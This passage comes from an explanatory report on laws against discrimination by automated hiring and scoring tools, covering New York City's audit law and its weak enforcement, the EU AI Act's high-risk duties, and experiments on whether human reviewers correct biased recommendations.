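If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The resulting ratio can be very different from the ratio of the groups' selection rates. In the earlier three-score example, more than half of the applicants score 0.1, so that is the median and the published ratio is 0.31. If the employer selects only people who score 0.8, the ratio of selection rates is 0.10.

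The audits do not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool makes more mistakes about qualified people in one group than in another. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio well below the four-fifths threshold and keep using the tool. The published figure may, however, help someone sue under other laws.

### Did employers comply?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

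Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, which the city's rules interpret narrowly as tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. If it concludes that its recruiters make the final decision, it publishes nothing, and an outsider cannot distinguish it from an employer that uses no tool or one that ignores the law.

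The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city had done little to investigate. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. It reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's information line with questions about automated hiring tools, and three-quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place.

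Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because candidates who never receive a notice may not know they have grounds to complain. Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results, since a bad result could attract lawsuits, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations carry fines of up to $1,500 each, and violations can accumulate daily.

New York's record is stronger evidence against the scope and enforcement of its law than against auditing itself. The law required employers to calculate ratios but not to improve them. Meta's system for housing advertisements, which had to meet court-supervised targets, reduced disparities.

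### The EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than any of these American laws in regulating how developers build a model. It classifies most systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to education as high-risk. Three sets of duties for high-risk systems relate directly to discrimination.

The first requires developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must also state what they assume the data measure. Stating these assumptions could expose a poor target, such as the hospital software's use of cost to represent medical need.

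Developers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their results and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and what they will do if harm occurs. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to assess its hiring model in this way.

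These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A system already on the market is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. For most of the systems discussed here, the developer will assess its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The duties have not started, so their effect on discrimination cannot yet be measured.

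### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

The laws in Colorado, California and the EU all give human judgement an important role, but in experiments, people often follow biased recommendations instead of correcting them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI system. The candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the CVs. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some still followed the bias even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

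Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task increased the selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by up to 13%. The participants were not making real hires, so recruiters who have to work with the person they choose might be more careful.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Despite their professional experience, participants followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as advice from a system programmed to be fair. The fair system made their choices less biased, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

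Human reviewers can also add bias when they override a model's recommendation. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky after the state told judges to consider risk scores. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### When human judgement helps

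Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined their decisions during a technical fault that caused the software to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

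*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' actual decisions with those the algorithm's score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 points under the score alone. The comparison does not show which decisions were better for the children.

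The difference probably comes from what the reviewers knew. The child welfare workers could use details of the report that the score did not capture. Participants in the CV experiment were choosing between similarly qualified people, so they could not tell from a single case that the recommendation was wrong, and the bias was visible only across many cases.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation may also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that this and similar designs that make people think first reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the result may not carry over to hiring.

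Colorado's definition of meaningful review fits this evidence fairly well. It requires reviewers to have training and the authority to change the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to simply default to the system's output. The experiments also support the state's proposed presumption that a score influenced a decision if the two agree. People can follow a recommendation they claim to discount, so a recruiter's claim to have decided independently is weak evidence unless the employer has a record of the recruiter's own assessment.

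Even excellent review changes little if it happens only on request. In the earlier postcode example, the employer rejected 50 qualified people from group A and 180 from group B. Suppose that 10% of the rejected applicants in each group ask for a review, that qualified people are as likely to ask as others, and that the reviewers make no mistakes. The reviews would lead to offers for 5 more people from group A and 18 more from group B. The ratio of the selection rates would rise only from 0.11 to 0.13, and 162 qualified people from group B would still have no offer. To find and remove the cause, the employer would have to compare the results for everyone and stop using postcodes.
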